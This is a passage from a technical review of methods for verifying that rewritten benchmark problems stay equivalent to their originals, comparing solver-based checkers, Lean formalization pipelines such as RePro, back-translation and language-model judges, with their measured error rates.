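
Graph comparison can also accept problems that aren't equivalent. No known method can quickly decide whether two graphs match in every case, so Wang and colleagues use a shortcut, the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. It gives each point a colour based on its data, then repeatedly updates that colour using the neighbours' colours. If the final colour counts differ, the graphs differ, but equal counts don't prove that the graphs match.

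Suppose an organizer wants the largest committee from six people, each of whom refuses to serve with two of the others. The organizer can pick three people if the refusals form one ring of six, but only two if they form two rings of three. Yet in both cases every person has two refusals and every refusal involves two people, so the colours never differ between the two problems. Wang and colleagues therefore first check whether the graph meets a condition under which the test is always right, and the committee graphs fail this check.

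*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025), the closest forerunner of SOVER, compares solutions. A language model proposes a formula for each variable of one problem in terms of the variables of the other. The formulas must be linear, which keeps them quick to compute. A solver then finds the best solution of one problem for one set of data, and a program uses the formulas to translate that solution and checks that it is both allowed and best in the other problem. EquivaMap makes three attempts and accepts the pair if any succeeds.

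EquivaMap handles the change from dollars to cents because it doesn't require the optimal values to be equal. It fails on the workshop because the translated solution, 100 desks, is allowed and best with or without the limit on bookshelves.

Robbins and colleagues, two of whom also worked on EquivaMap, built a harder collection called FormulationBench. On 54 pairs from it, EquivaMap was right 81.5% of the time, slightly less often than a plain comparison of optimal values (83.3%). Its errors fell into clear groups:

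- It accepted all three pairs in which an added constraint removes valid solutions for some data but not for the data tested.
- It accepted both pairs that rewrite numbers digit by digit in a way that doesn't work for all data. (Two digits, for instance, can't represent 100 desks.)
- It rejected all five valid pairs that need a nonlinear translation, which its linear formulas can't express.

### How often SOVER was right

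Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested SOVER on 2,178 pairs of linear and integer problems from a collection that Zhai and colleagues had made. Each pair sets an original beside a version changed in one of nine ways, six of which preserve the problem. SOVER classified 2,173 pairs correctly, and EquivaMap, which they reran with its published code, classified 1,935. Adding up the counts for each kind of change separates the two types of error:

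| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 1,449) | Different pairs rejected (of 729) |
|---|---|---|
| SOVER | 1,446 | 727 |
| EquivaMap, rerun | 1,260 | 675 |
| Graph comparison | 651 | 718 |
| Text matching | 324 | 729 |

Text matching caught every altered problem, but only because it rejected almost everything that wasn't nearly a copy. Language models asked directly whether two problems were equivalent accepted fewer than half of the equivalent pairs.

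In the column of different pairs, 486 of the 729 replace the original with an unrelated problem, which even a crude test can detect. The other 243 drop constraints from the original and are the informative cases. SOVER classified 241 of these correctly and EquivaMap 197.

It is unclear how hard those 243 pairs are, because two papers describe the dropped constraints differently. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe them as inactive at the best solution, like the limit on bookshelves. Zhai and colleagues, who made the pairs, describe them as tight, meaning that the best solution lies exactly at the limit. Dropping a tight constraint usually changes the best solution, so comparing best solutions would usually catch it too.

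The rerun of EquivaMap also calls for some caution, because Zhai and colleagues had reported 100% for every kind of change. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal blame the errors on inaccurate mappings. That is plausible for the 57 errors on pairs that replace the variables with linear combinations, but less so for the 77 on rescaled objectives. If only the objective changes, the mapping should be no harder than for renamed variables, where EquivaMap made nine errors. In Robbins and colleagues' own test, EquivaMap was right on both rescaled pairs. Some of the gap between 1,935 and 2,173 may therefore come from the rerun rather than the method.

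SOVER was right on 111 of 116 comparisons from an earlier version of FormulationBench. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal also wrote 150 pairs of nonlinear problems, a third of them altered in ways meant to be hard to spot. SOVER classified 149 of these pairs correctly. The exception was an equivalent pair for which the language model left the mapping incomplete.

SOVER took about seven seconds per pair of linear or integer problems. Z3's proofs took only 0.03 seconds of that, and the language model's search for a mapping took nearly all the rest.

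### When the model proposes a wrong mapping

A wrong mapping usually makes SOVER reject a faithful rewrite. Suppose the model mixes up suppliers A and B, who can deliver 60 and 70 units respectively. After the substitution, A can deliver 70 and B 60. Z3 finds a counterexample, such as 65 units from A and 35 from B, and the pair fails even though the problems are identical. A wrong mapping would cause a false acceptance only if it made both the allowed plans and their ranking match, which seldom happens by accident.

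A failed mapping therefore doesn't prove that two problems differ, since another mapping might work. If Zhu and Xu's program finds no mapping, it records "unknown". It reports that the allowed plans differ only after trying every permitted mapping and finding a counterexample for each, which is practical only when there are at most seven variables and none is yes/no. Because of this caution, the program reached a verdict on the allowed plans for only 246 of the 571 pairs for which it found a mapping.

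The more dangerous mistake is a mapping that fits the formulas but not their meaning. Suppose a rewriter swaps the two products, so that desks earn $30 with a limit of 70, and bookshelves earn $50 with no limit of their own. If the mapping sends desks to bookshelves and vice versa, the formulas become identical and SOVER will certify the pair. The proof is correct, because the problems are the same after that renaming. But if the question is how many desks to make, the answer has changed from 100 to 0.

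SOVER's prompts instruct the model to consider what each variable describes, which should prevent most such swaps, but they also require the equations to become identical after the substitution. If a mapping fails, the correction prompt states this and forbids the model to return the same mapping. When a rewrite has altered the problem, these instructions push the model towards any mapping that makes the formulas agree. Setting the mapping by rule is safer. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) matches variables by name, role and type, and leaves a pair undecided if a variable has no match.

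A mapping can also hide part of a problem. Suppose the original workshop makes only desks, up to 100 of them at $50 each, and the rewrite adds bookshelves at $60 that take the same time. A mapping that sets the number of bookshelves to zero makes the two problems look identical, although the best plan in the rewrite is 100 bookshelves. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's theorem carries over to the original variables only if the mapping pairs the plans one-to-one, which this one does not. The prompts specify unique matches, but neither of the two Z3 queries tests for them. A checker could catch the problem with a third query that searches for an allowed plan in the rewrite that no plan in the original maps to.

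SOVER can treat a number, such as the limit of 70, as a symbol, and the model then maps the symbols to one another. The resulting proof holds for every value of the limit, but only if both problems use the same one. If the rewrite has changed 70 to 80, the symbolic proof will still succeed, so an evaluator who keeps the old answer key must also compare the values.

### Fixed sizes and numerical tolerance

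Z3 needs a definite list of variables, so SOVER expands each template to a fixed size and proves equivalence for that size only. That is enough for a word problem with fixed numbers. But SOVER would pass EvoCut's constraint against triangles if it checked only five cities, even though the constraint fails for three cities.

Robbins and colleagues' system FLARE covers every problem size by having a language model write a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step. On the 54 pairs from FormulationBench, FLARE proved all 42 valid rewrites and certified none of the 12 invalid ones. Each pair took almost seven minutes and cost $1.18 on average. A failed attempt doesn't show that a rewrite is invalid, because the model may have missed a proof. Even when FLARE correctly refuses to certify a rewrite, the result applies only to the translation of the data it was given.

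Bhattacharyya and Baranwal give a nonlinear example in which a facility must store at least 100 cubic metres of water in two cylindrical tanks, 3 and 4 metres high. One version of the problem chooses the tanks' volumes and the other chooses their radii, with *V* = π*r*²*h*. To compare the two versions, SOVER uses another solver, dReal, which can handle nonlinear functions such as exponentials but only within a numerical tolerance.

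It checks that every allowed radius gives an allowed volume and that every allowed volume can be reached. The second check is essential. For example, the first tank may hold up to 60 cubic metres. If a rewrite capped its radius at 2 metres, every radius would still give an allowed volume, but the tank could hold only about 38 cubic metres, so the cheapest plan, which fills it to 60, would be impossible.

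When dReal finds that a mismatch formula has no solution, that result is exact. But the formulas cover only mismatches larger than a set margin, 0.001 in the experiments, and the objective values of the best solutions need to agree only to within 0.001. A rewrite that raised the required storage by a hundred-thousandth of a cubic metre could therefore pass. An error that small makes no difference when building tanks, but it can matter in a mathematics problem whose answer must be exact.

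### Both problems must already be formulas

SOVER begins with code, so its proof doesn't cover the translation of an English problem into formulas. If whoever writes the formulas for a rewritten problem has also read the original, they may include a condition that the rewritten text has dropped. The same can happen with a test program.

Two formulas can match and still misread the problem, as Zhang and colleagues' ORSMT shows. Language models of six sizes wrote both a mathematical model and a program for 3,034 optimization problems stated in words, and a solver checked whether the two agreed. Automatic repairs raised agreement from 43.2% to 88.2% of cases, but only 40.2% of the outputs both agreed and gave the right answer, so more than half of the matching pairs had a wrong answer. When a sentence from the problem has been translated into a formula, ORSMT can also test whether the mathematical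 model and the program enforce it. This can catch an omission they share, but the test depends on the translation.

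## Translating the rewrite into a formal language

Before a solver or proof assistant can check a rewrite, someone has to translate it from English into formulas. Researchers call this translation a formalization. Proving the formal statement does not show that it means the same as the rewrite.

Mistakes in a formalization can be hard to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone numbers the seats with natural numbers and writes the rule about Ann and Ben as (*a* − *b*)² ≠ 1. This formula would forbid exactly the seatings in which they are neighbours if the seat numbers were integers, but with natural numbers *a* − *b* is 0 whenever Ann sits to the left of Ben, so it forbids only the seatings with Ann directly to Ben's right. Lean will accept a proof that there are 96 seatings, although the answer to the English problem is 72.

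Lean rejects statements that aren't well formed. But *FMC* (2025), which covers competition problems that language models translated into Lean, reports that statements can pass this check and still omit a condition, add a wrong assumption or state the wrong goal.

### Why no proof covers the translation

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) argues that no machine can prove a translation faithful, because a proof only relates formal statements to one another. To prove that a formal statement *S* matches an English question, we would first need a formal version of the question, *S*′, and then we would have to show that *S*′ matches the question, which is the same problem again. At some point a reader has to judge whether a formula means the same thing as the English.

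They conclude that this reader must be a person, but a language model can read both texts too. Their argument shows only that the last step is a judgment, which can be wrong.

A reader may have far less to check than the proof assistant does. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a complete Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files and found 20.6 megabytes of proof but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements. However, the statements introduce 218 new definitions, and a reader must compare each one with its usual meaning.

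One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from the operator algebras built from them. Critics objected that the groups in the counterexample lack a property the conjecture requires. But the formal statement includes that property, and Kallel and El Louadi say it uses the standard definition, so Lean has checked that these groups have it. A critic can still question whether the statement's 22 local definitions together express Connes's conjecture, but judging this takes a specialist who also reads Lean.

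Statements of school problems are much easier to read, but a benchmark has hundreds of them, so evaluators usually have a language model read them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) measured how well this works on three collections of harder mathematics. When asked directly whether each Lean statement matched its source, GPT-5.5 accepted 28 of 289 wrong statements in one collection, 10 of 106 in another and 26 of 204 in the third, or roughly 9 to 13%. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 21 to 25%. These rates are only a rough guide, because some of the labels were wrong and school problems may be easier to judge.

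A contradiction among the assumptions is especially dangerous because every conclusion then follows. Mei and Douglas examined a statement about the zeros of a function, which the source lists in order of absolute value but the Lean version listed in order of real part. No list in that order exists, because there are always more zeros with smaller real parts. All the model judges they tested accepted the translation, and the proof passed Lean's check. They caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the same proof again. The proof still worked, so it had never depended on the conclusion.

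### RePro, stage by stage

RePro, the method of Zhou and colleagues, is the fullest attempt so far to use a proof assistant in rewriting a benchmark. It has eight stages, and a candidate that fails at any of them is discarded or regenerated:

| Stage | Who does it | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewriting | Qwen3-Max | A new problem, usually with new numbers |
| 2. Feasibility screen | Qwen3-Max | Problems it judges clear, consistent and realistic |
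| 3. Formalization | Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B | Lean statements that compile |
| 4. Semantic screen | Qwen3-Max, asked three times | Statements it calls consistent with the rewrite all three times |
| 5. Proof search | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, up to three tries | Candidate proofs |
| 6. Proof check | Lean | Complete, valid proofs |
| 7. Answer extraction | A language model and a text search | Answers that appear literally in the proof |
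| 8. Target check | A language model | Answers to the question the rewrite asks |

In one published case, the original problem is to find the price of a page in cents when James pays $5 for two notebooks of 50 pages each. Qwen3-Max rewrites this as a problem about a student who pays $16 for four sketchbooks of 80 sheets each. Its instructions are to keep the mathematical structure, difficulty and type of answer, and not to solve the new problem. In the second stage, it solves the new problem as part of judging whether the statement is clear and the result makes sense.

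The formalizer then writes a Lean theorem that amounts to (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5. A theorem has to state what it claims, so it includes the proposed answer. If that answer is wrong, the theorem is false and nobody can prove it.

The semantic screen compares the theorem with the rewritten text. Qwen3-Max checks for missing or extra conditions, wrong quantities, a different target, and mistakes such as failing to round up when a buyer needs whole items. It isn't given the original problem or the proof. A translation passes only if all three verdicts are favourable, but the model runs at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, so the three verdicts will be nearly identical. If one verdict misses 10% of bad translations, three independent verdicts would miss only 0.1%, but three copies of the same verdict still miss 10%. Qwen3-Max also wrote the rewritten text,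 so if it misused a phrase there, it may misinterpret that phrase in the same way during the screen.

Once the prover has found a proof, Lean checks every step, and RePro rejects any proof that contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. A model then copies the answer from the proof without doing any arithmetic. If the proof contains only 2 + 3, the model must not return 5. This rule keeps the last stages from solving the problem again without verification. The copied number might still belong to an intermediate step, so another prompt has a model check whether it is the quantity requested.

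### What RePro proves

Only the sixth stage proves anything, and it proves the answer to the formal statement. Zhou and colleagues say so and describe the semantic screen as a filter. The value of the proof depends on how much of the problem remains to be solved in the proof.

For the sketchbooks, Lean checks only that 1,600 divided by 320 is 5. The hard part of a grade-school word problem is deciding what to multiply and divide, and the formalizer has already done that. If it had not converted dollars to cents, the theorem would have been 16 / 320 = 1/20, which is just as easy to prove.

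In another published case, Lean checks the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. The problem involves two square plots, each 1,873 metres on a side. One plot's sides are lengthened by *y* metres and the other's are shortened by *y* metres, and the question is how small *y* can be if the areas must differ by at least the area of an original plot. The theorem states that *y* = 1873/4 meets this condition and that no smaller positive value does.

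Natural numbers can also cause errors here. One formal statement in the paper computes a landlord's yearly profit from four tenants who each pay $350 a month, with monthly expenses of $1,100. It stores every amount as a natural number, which is harmless because the profit is positive. If a rewriter raised the monthly expenses to $1,500, the landlord would lose $1,200 a year, but the same formula would give a profit of 0, and Lean would confirm it.

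Human auditors found no wrong answer keys among 600 of RePro's problems, so few errors of this kind seem to have got through. This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but it comes from the audit rather than the Lean proofs.

RePro also doesn't establish that a rewrite is equivalent to its original. It deliberately changes the numbers, and its instructions let the rewriter modify constraints. None of the published prompts after the first stage includes the original problem. If the rewriter replaced the rule about Ann and Ben with one that keeps Ann off the ends, the new problem would be clear and solvable, with a provable answer of 72. If it dropped the rule, RePro could certify 120 as the answer. Both answer keys would be right, so no model would be graded unfairly, but the rewritten test would no longer measure quite the same skill.

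On the easiest level of MATH, the small model Qwen2-1.5B scored 21.1 points lower on RePro's rewritten problems than on the originals, while some other models improved. Wrong answer keys can't explain the drop, but harder problems might. Zhou and colleagues found that a problem's drop in accuracy was almost unrelated to changes in its length or numbers, but weakly correlated with the length of the new solution (0.17). They treat the drops only as possible signs of memorization.

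New numbers don't guarantee a new answer, either. James's pages and the student's sheets both cost 5 cents each, so a model that had memorized the original answer would get the rewrite right.

### Which problems survive

As mentioned earlier, RePro keeps far more easy problems than hard ones. The share falls at every level of MATH:

| Source | Candidates kept |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.3% |
| MATH, level 1 (easiest) | 92.2% |
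| MATH, level 2 | 75.8% |
| MATH, level 3 | 73.9% |
| MATH, level 4 | 57.1% |
| MATH, level 5 (hardest) | 33.7% |

If an evaluator started with equal numbers of problems from the five MATH levels and kept only those that passed, the hardest level would shrink from 20% of the test to about 10%, and the easiest would grow to 28%. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by drawing more candidates at the harder levels, roughly 590 at level 5 and 220 at level 1. The final set is balanced by level but MATH isn't, so overall scores on the two aren't comparable.

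Allowing more attempts at each proof saves many candidates that would otherwise be rejected. RePro kept 76.2% of GSM8K candidates with one attempt and 88.3% with three, so about half of those that failed with one attempt passed with two more. Some failures were unrelated to mathematics. With another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, over 94% of failed proofs contained stray control markers that broke the code.

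RePro produced nothing from 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. This result reflects the size of its provers, which are small by current standards at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Such models prove only 3 to 7% of the statements in FIMO, a collection of olympiad-level problems, even with 32 attempts per statement.

Larger systems can now prove far harder theorems in Lean. Most of the ten problems in OpenAI's August 2026 release had been open for decades, and the reported computing cost was under $2,000 a problem. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September. With a prover that strong, the check should seldom fail on an AIME problem for lack of a proof. The formalizer would still have to translate the problem correctly,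 and longer, subtler problems leave more room for mistakes.

### Translating the rewrite back

When the original exists in a formal language, a checker can use back-translation, which means translating the rewrite back into that language and comparing the result with the original. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) used this method for counting problems. Each problem is generated as a short program in the language Cofola, and a solver computes the exact answer. Templates then turn the program into rather stiff English, with sets called "set₀" and elements called "e₄".

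To find out whether this wording affected scores, they had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the problems as ordinary textbook questions. They gave it both the English problem and its Cofola program. For example, a problem about selecting 7 of 10 elements became one about a coach picking a debate team. The same model then translated each rewrite back into Cofola, using a dictionary that matches English phrases to commands. If the solver's count for the new program equalled the original count, the rewrite was accepted. Otherwise the model rewrote the problem again, up to a limit. This produced 661 accepted pairs, of which they used a random 300.

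The method catches many dropped conditions. If a rewrite of the seating problem omits the rule about Ann and Ben and the translator follows the text, the solver returns 120 instead of 72. The method can't guarantee, for two reasons, that every accepted rewrite encodes the same counting problem, although Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues say it does.

The translator may restore a condition that the rewrite left out. Suppose the original asks how many ways there are to pick five different flavours from ten, which is 252. The rewriter turns this into a bowl of five scoops from a shop with ten flavours, but omits the condition that the flavours must differ. Flavours can now repeat, so the answer is 2,002. The translator must choose between two Cofola commands, one for selection without repetition and one for selection with it. Textbook questions usually call for the first, and if the translator uses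 it here, the solver returns 252 and the faulty rewrite passes the check. Using one model for both jobs makes this more likely, because the model may fill in the same conditions when translating that it leaves out when rewriting.

Even with a perfect translation, comparing counts can't distinguish two different problems that have the same count, such as the seating problem and the end-seat rewrite. The debate team can be chosen in 120 ways, which is also the number of ways to choose 3 people from 10 or to line up 5 people. Coincidences are less likely for some of CombEval's larger answers, such as 331,776.

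Retrying can concentrate these errors in the problems that are hardest to rewrite. Suppose the rewriter drops an awkward condition in 90% of attempts, and the translator restores it in 20% of those cases. Then 18% of attempts pass with the condition missing from the rewrite, and at most 10% pass with it present, so if the rewriter retries until a version passes, that version will probably lack the condition.

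CombEval's results suggest that the rewrites didn't often change the count. GPT-5.5 gave the expected answer to about 94.5% of them, so probably no more than about one in twenty has a different count. This estimate would be too low if GPT-5.5 also filled in missing conditions by default, and it doesn't include rewrites that changed the problem but kept the same count.

A simple improvement would be to compare the two Cofola programs condition by condition, as well as by their counts. Another is to use different models for translating and comparing. Mei and Douglas do this when they check Lean statements, with Gemini 3.1 Pro translating the Lean code back into English and GPT-5.5 comparing the result with the source. They first remove all comments from the code so that the translator can't copy the intended meaning from them. Translating from Lean also gives the translator fewer conditions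 to fill in out of habit, because Lean code states conditions that English often leaves out. *FMC* also uses back-translation to check its Lean statements, and reports that it improves accuracy overall despite adding some noise.

The extra checks by Mei and Douglas also show how much back-translation can miss. They test some statements numerically, evaluating both sides of a formula at sample points. In a collection of graduate-level problems, this flagged 41 statements that the dataset had labelled correct, and all 41 turned out to have defects. Most of the defects were already in the source, and a faithful translation copies them.

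A translator can fill gaps even if the target is ordinary language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite proofs as short English modules with explicit premises and conclusions. A model then checks the modules one at a time, using a separate prompt. They acknowledge that the rewritten proof can differ from the original, and add an optional loop in which a model compares the two and corrects discrepancies. Without this loop, a translator that repaired a faulty step would hide the error they were looking for.

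### Proving two formal statements equivalent

If the original and the rewrite both have formalizations, a prover can try to show that they are equivalent. The 2025 test BEq and its successor BEq+ do this by deriving each statement from the other. But Yu and colleagues point out that any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because a prover can ignore the assumption and use the known proof of the conclusion.

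This is a serious problem for benchmarks, because a formalized question with its correct answer filled in is a theorem. "There are 72 seatings with Ann and Ben apart" and "there are 120 seatings of five people" are both true, so BEq+ with a strong enough prover would accept the rewrite that drops the rule about Ann and Ben.

Yu and colleagues propose a stricter relation. It first matches the variables of the two statements, then treats two cases separately:

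- If the statements have assumptions, the assumptions must be equivalent to each other and the conclusions must be equivalent to each other, under the same matching of variables. "If *x* > 0 then *x* + *y* > 0" matches "if *b* > 0 then *a* + *b* > 0", with *x* as *b* and *y* as *a*.
- If they have none, they must assert the same relation between equal quantities. So *a* < *b* doesn't match *a* + 1 < *b* + 1, although each follows from the other.

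The ACE checker labels two statements equivalent or different only if it can certify that verdict, and otherwise returns an inconclusive result. BEq+ has no inconclusive result, so a failed search for a proof looks the same as a real difference.

They compared the methods on pairs of Lean statements from an existing collection, and on 50 pairs of unrelated theorems written to expose the weakness of BEq+. The table also includes LeanScorer, which has a language model score each part of a translation:

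| Method | Faithful pairs accepted (of 787) | Different pairs accepted (of 2,236) | Unrelated theorems accepted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BEq+ with its standard prover | 60.7% | 0.1% | 94–96% |
| BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 0.7% | 94–96% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.4% | 5.1% | 4% |

The last column is an extreme case by design, and BEq+ made few false acceptances on ordinary pairs. But the number rose from 2 to 16 when GPT-5.6 Luna was the prover, because a stronger prover can prove more unrelated theorems. The provers of late 2026 would increase it further. ACE avoids this problem but wrongly certifies about a third of the faithful pairs as different.

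The labels depend on how strictly people define a faithful translation. The collection has 1,127 pairs labeled as equivalent, but the team accepted only 787 of them in an audit that GPT-6 Astra helped with. One rejected pair states a fact about odd natural numbers in one version and about odd integers in the other.

Even the stricter relation can match benchmark questions that pose different problems. Suppose the original is translated as "the number of seatings with Ann and Ben apart equals 72" and the rewrite as "the number of seatings with Ann not at an end equals 72". These statements match by definition because neither has assumptions, both assert an equality, and the quantities on each side are provably equal. A checker should instead compare the rules that determine which seatings are counted, as the solver did for this pair in the previous section.

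Other successors of BEq measure similarity instead of proving equivalence. Mei and Douglas mention GTED, which compares the operation trees of two statements, and ASSESS, which combines structure with meaning. A similarity score can't prove that a rewrite is equivalent to the original, since dropping one short condition changes very little of the tree.

### Layers of checks in FormInv

FormInv, Thomas and Thomas's test of reworded theorems, contains 103 theorems from Lean's main mathematical library and 657 rewordings of them. Lean has verified only the originals, although Thomas and Thomas call the test Lean-verified. The evidence for the rewordings depends on the type of change. Algebraic rewordings were checked with computer algebra, an expert read every reworded definition, and people read a 20% sample of surface changes, such as synonyms. For some other changes, Thomas and Thomas relied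 on a template to preserve the meaning, but the template failed for the connecting phrases described earlier.

They also wrote 18 Lean proofs about individual rewordings. Some prove that a type of change is safe, such as replacing *a* ≥ *b* with *b* ≤ *a*. Others prove by counterexample that a faulty rewording is false. The proofs cover representative cases, and certifying the whole set remains future work.

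Some faults arose because English leaves out information that Lean requires. In one theorem, the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. The formal version specifies a kind of number for which this is true, but the reworded version refers only to "a number". Claude correctly answered that the reworded statement was false and gave the imaginary unit *i* as a counterexample, since |*i*|² is 1 and *i*² is −1.

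In the last layer, nine models vote on whether each theorem is true or false. The vote flags a rewording if at least six models get it wrong after getting the original right. This needs no formalization and costs under $10, but it works only if the fault changes the expected answer. In a separate trial, the vote caught all eight faulty rewordings that had become false and missed one whose truth value hadn't changed.

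The vote also fails when models answer the problem the writer intended instead of the one written. It missed the garbled MathCheck paraphrase about Alex's weight because the models still gave the original problem's answer.

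## Language models as judges of equivalence

Many teams have a language model read both problems in English and decide whether they have the same solutions, without converting them to formulas. This costs a few cents per pair, but the verdict comes without a proof, so an evaluator needs to know how often the model wrongly accepts a pair and how often it wrongly rejects one.

### Three ways to ask

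The simplest prompt shows the judge both problems and asks whether they are equivalent. Two programs are equivalent exactly when they give identical outputs for every possible input. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues) tests whether models can recognize this, using 2,400 pairs of programs. For word problems, a prompt may ask only whether "the meaning" is the same, so the judge has to decide what that covers.

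A single verdict can also combine several questions. Zhu and Xu point out that two optimization models can allow the same plans but have opposite objectives, as when one version of the workshop problem maximizes profit and the other minimizes it. Their program therefore reports a separate result for each relation, while a yes-or-no prompt leaves the judge to choose which relation to check.

Another approach is to give the judge a list of things to compare, such as the quantities, the rules and the question asked. This should expose the rewrite that keeps Ann off the ends, because it lacks the original's rule about Ann and Ben. But a list tends to miss conditions that neither text states. In the rewrite with two identical books, the judge will detect the change only if the list includes whether the items can be told apart. The judge may also reject a harmless addition, such as a limit of 100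 desks that already follows from the other limits.

Judging one piece at a time seems to help most with long texts. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge mathematical proofs both piece by piece and as a whole. On competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after repeated runs, and the piecewise method raised fewer false alarms. On research papers, which are longer, the piecewise method also found clearly more errors. A school word problem is only a few sentences long, so splitting it up may help little.

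The judge can also solve both problems and compare the answers, but this misses rewrites that change the problem without changing its answer, such as the end-seat one. When Robbins and colleagues tested this method on optimization problems, using an ordinary solver to find the answers, comparing optimal values wrongly accepted seven of the 12 invalid rewrites. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* adds that solving is uninformative when a problem has no solution. If two seating problems each have contradictory rules, for example, there are no answers to compare.

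If a language model solves both the original problem and the rewrite so that their answers can be compared, its own mistakes can affect the result. A model that solves 95% of problems, with unrelated errors on the two versions, gets both right only about 90% of the time, so the check will reject nearly 10% of faithful rewrites.

### Judges that reject valid rewrites

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tried two prompted judges on the 2,178 optimization pairs they used to test their solver-based system, SOVER. One judge received a plain prompt from Zhai and colleagues that asks for a yes-or-no classification. The other, a version of Google's Gemini, had to reason step by step first. The table shows how many pairs each judge classified correctly:

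| Change to the problem | Pairs | Plain prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and parameters renamed | 243 | 152 | 226 |
| Objective rescaled | 243 | 82 | 157 |
| Part of the objective moved into a constraint | 243 | 84 | 110 |
| Binary variables substituted | 234 | 56 | 79 |
| Slack variables added, to measure the unused part of a limit | 243 | 57 | 60 |
| Linear combinations substituted for variables | 243 | 1 | 6 |
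| **All equivalent pairs** | 1,449 | 432 | 638 |
| **All different pairs** | 729 | 725 | 720 |

The judge with the plain prompt recognized only 30% of the equivalent pairs, and the judge with step-by-step reasoning recognized 44%. Both caught about 99% of the non-equivalent pairs, but, as with text matching, this is easy for a judge that rejects most pairs.

Many of the judge's wrong rejections may have come from following the definition of equivalence in the step-by-step prompt. The prompt defines two problems as equivalent only if renaming, reordering and simple rearrangement of the constraints can turn one into the other. This excludes four of the changes in the table that the benchmark labels as equivalent: moving part of the objective, substituting binary variables, adding slack variables and substituting linear combinations. These four changes account for 708 of the judge's 811 wrong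 rejections. The judge was right 93% of the time on renaming, which the prompt explicitly allows.

On other tasks, models tend to make the opposite error and accept pairs that aren't equivalent. With database queries, they have recognized nearly all the equivalent pairs but at most about 70% of the non-equivalent ones. GPT-5.5 accepted roughly one in ten of the wrong Lean translations that Mei and Douglas showed it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates on one task will hold on another. It is safer to mix in some rewrites that are known to have different solutions from their originals and count how many the judge accepts.

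### Stronger models with a better prompt

Newer models do much better when the prompt specifies what counts as equivalent. Robbins and colleagues built a judge called FLARE-NL as a less resource-intensive alternative to their Lean-based system. Its prompt contains both problems in mathematical notation, an exact definition of a valid reformulation, every assumption about the data, and the translation from one problem's data to the other's. The judge may not add assumptions and must reject the rewrite if it is uncertain.

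They ran it three times on the 54 pairs from FormulationBench, which gave 36 verdicts on invalid rewrites and 126 on valid ones. They then repeated the test without the definition, and again with unstated assumptions left for the judge to fill in. The table counts the wrong verdicts:

| Judge and type of error | Full prompt | No definition | Assumptions left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, invalid accepted (of 36) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
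| Claude Opus 5, valid rejected (of 126) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, invalid accepted | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, valid rejected | 6 | 6 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, invalid accepted | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, valid rejected | 8 | 13 | 26 |

With the full prompt, Opus 5 matched the Lean-based system on every pair at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. (A few of DeepSeek's rejections may not be real judgments, because the team counted an answer that ran out of space as a rejection.)

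Removing the definition either increased false rejections or changed nothing. False acceptances appeared when the judges had to supply the assumptions themselves. For example, a judge that assumes no tour has exactly three cities will accept EvoCut's constraint against triangles.

Rewritten word problems resemble the last column more than the first, because everyday English leaves much unstated, such as that the five people are distinct and that each takes one seat. The perfect score is also based on only 12 invalid rewrites. Even if these were a random sample, a judge that misses up to 22% of invalid rewrites could still have caught all 12, and running the same pairs three times doesn't change that.

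Accuracy also depends on the model. On eight pairs about the travelling-salesman problem, GPT-4.1, an older model without step-by-step reasoning, rejected every valid rewrite in all three runs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on the same pairs, even with reasoning switched off.

### How many altered rewrites remain

The share of altered rewrites left after a check depends on three rates. Let *a* be the share of rewrites that are altered before the check, *m* the share of altered rewrites that the judge misses, and *r* the share of faithful rewrites that it wrongly rejects. Then the altered share among the accepted rewrites is

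*am* / (*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites change the problem's solutions, and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the other 900, accepting 882. If it also accepts half of the 100 faulty rewrites, those 50 make up 5.4% of the accepted set. Accepting only 10 of them lowers the share to 1.1%.

If a judge had the same error rates as the plain prompt on the optimization pairs, only about 0.2% of the rewrites it kept would be altered. But it would discard 70% of the faithful rewrites, and most of the non-equivalent pairs the plain prompt caught were unrelated problems, which are easy to tell apart.

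The same judge can do far worse on problems that are hard to rewrite. Suppose only 20% of attempts at such a problem are faithful, and the judge misses 30% of the altered ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 196 of the 200 faithful rewrites and 240 of the 800 altered ones pass, so about 55% of the accepted rewrites are altered. To bring that share below 5%, the judge could miss no more than about 1.3% of the altered rewrites.

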